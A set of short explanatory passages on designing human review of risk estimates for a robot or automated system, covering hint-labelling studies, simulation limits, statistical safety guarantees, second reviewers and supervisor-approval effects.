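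Mandel and colleagues asked for a reason only when a worker called a hint safe. A system could likewise ask for one only when an edit lowers a risk estimate. A reviewer could then treat "someone fitted a gate on Monday" differently from "it looks fine". The software in the hint study couldn't make that distinction, because it checked only the length and reading level of each explanation. A large "Skip" button, meant to make workers consider whether they were sure, also appeared to raise precision, though by less. A "not sure" button would take a caretaker almost no effort to use and might prevent some guesses.

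Simulation requires little effort from the user, but its results are only as good as the simulator. Mandel and colleagues note that learning safe behaviour this way would require a near-perfect simulator, which isn't available for most real applications. A simulator built from the stairwell robot's own records would reproduce the robot's mistake about the stairs.

Testing against real experience avoids this circularity. In UMass' *safe and fair machine learning* project, a user defines undesirable behaviour, and the algorithm guarantees with high probability that it will avoid it. Such a guarantee requires data. To be 95% confident that the risk on the stairs is below 0.08, the robot would need 36 crossings without a fall, because 0.92³⁶ is just under 0.05. Someone would have to walk beside the robot to catch it, which is a lot of work for one edit.

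Adding a second person could achieve more with less work if the two people's mistakes were independent. Suppose half of all proposed actions are safe and a single "safe" label is right 87% of the time. When two people independently label an action "safe", they would be right about 98% of the time, enough to pass the 92% test. But two caretakers who have never seen the robot fall are likely to make the same mistake.

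Fogliato and colleagues found that Allegheny County's hotline staff had a slight tendency to follow the tool when disagreeing with it required a supervisor's approval. Requiring approval may therefore discourage correct edits as well as mistaken ones.
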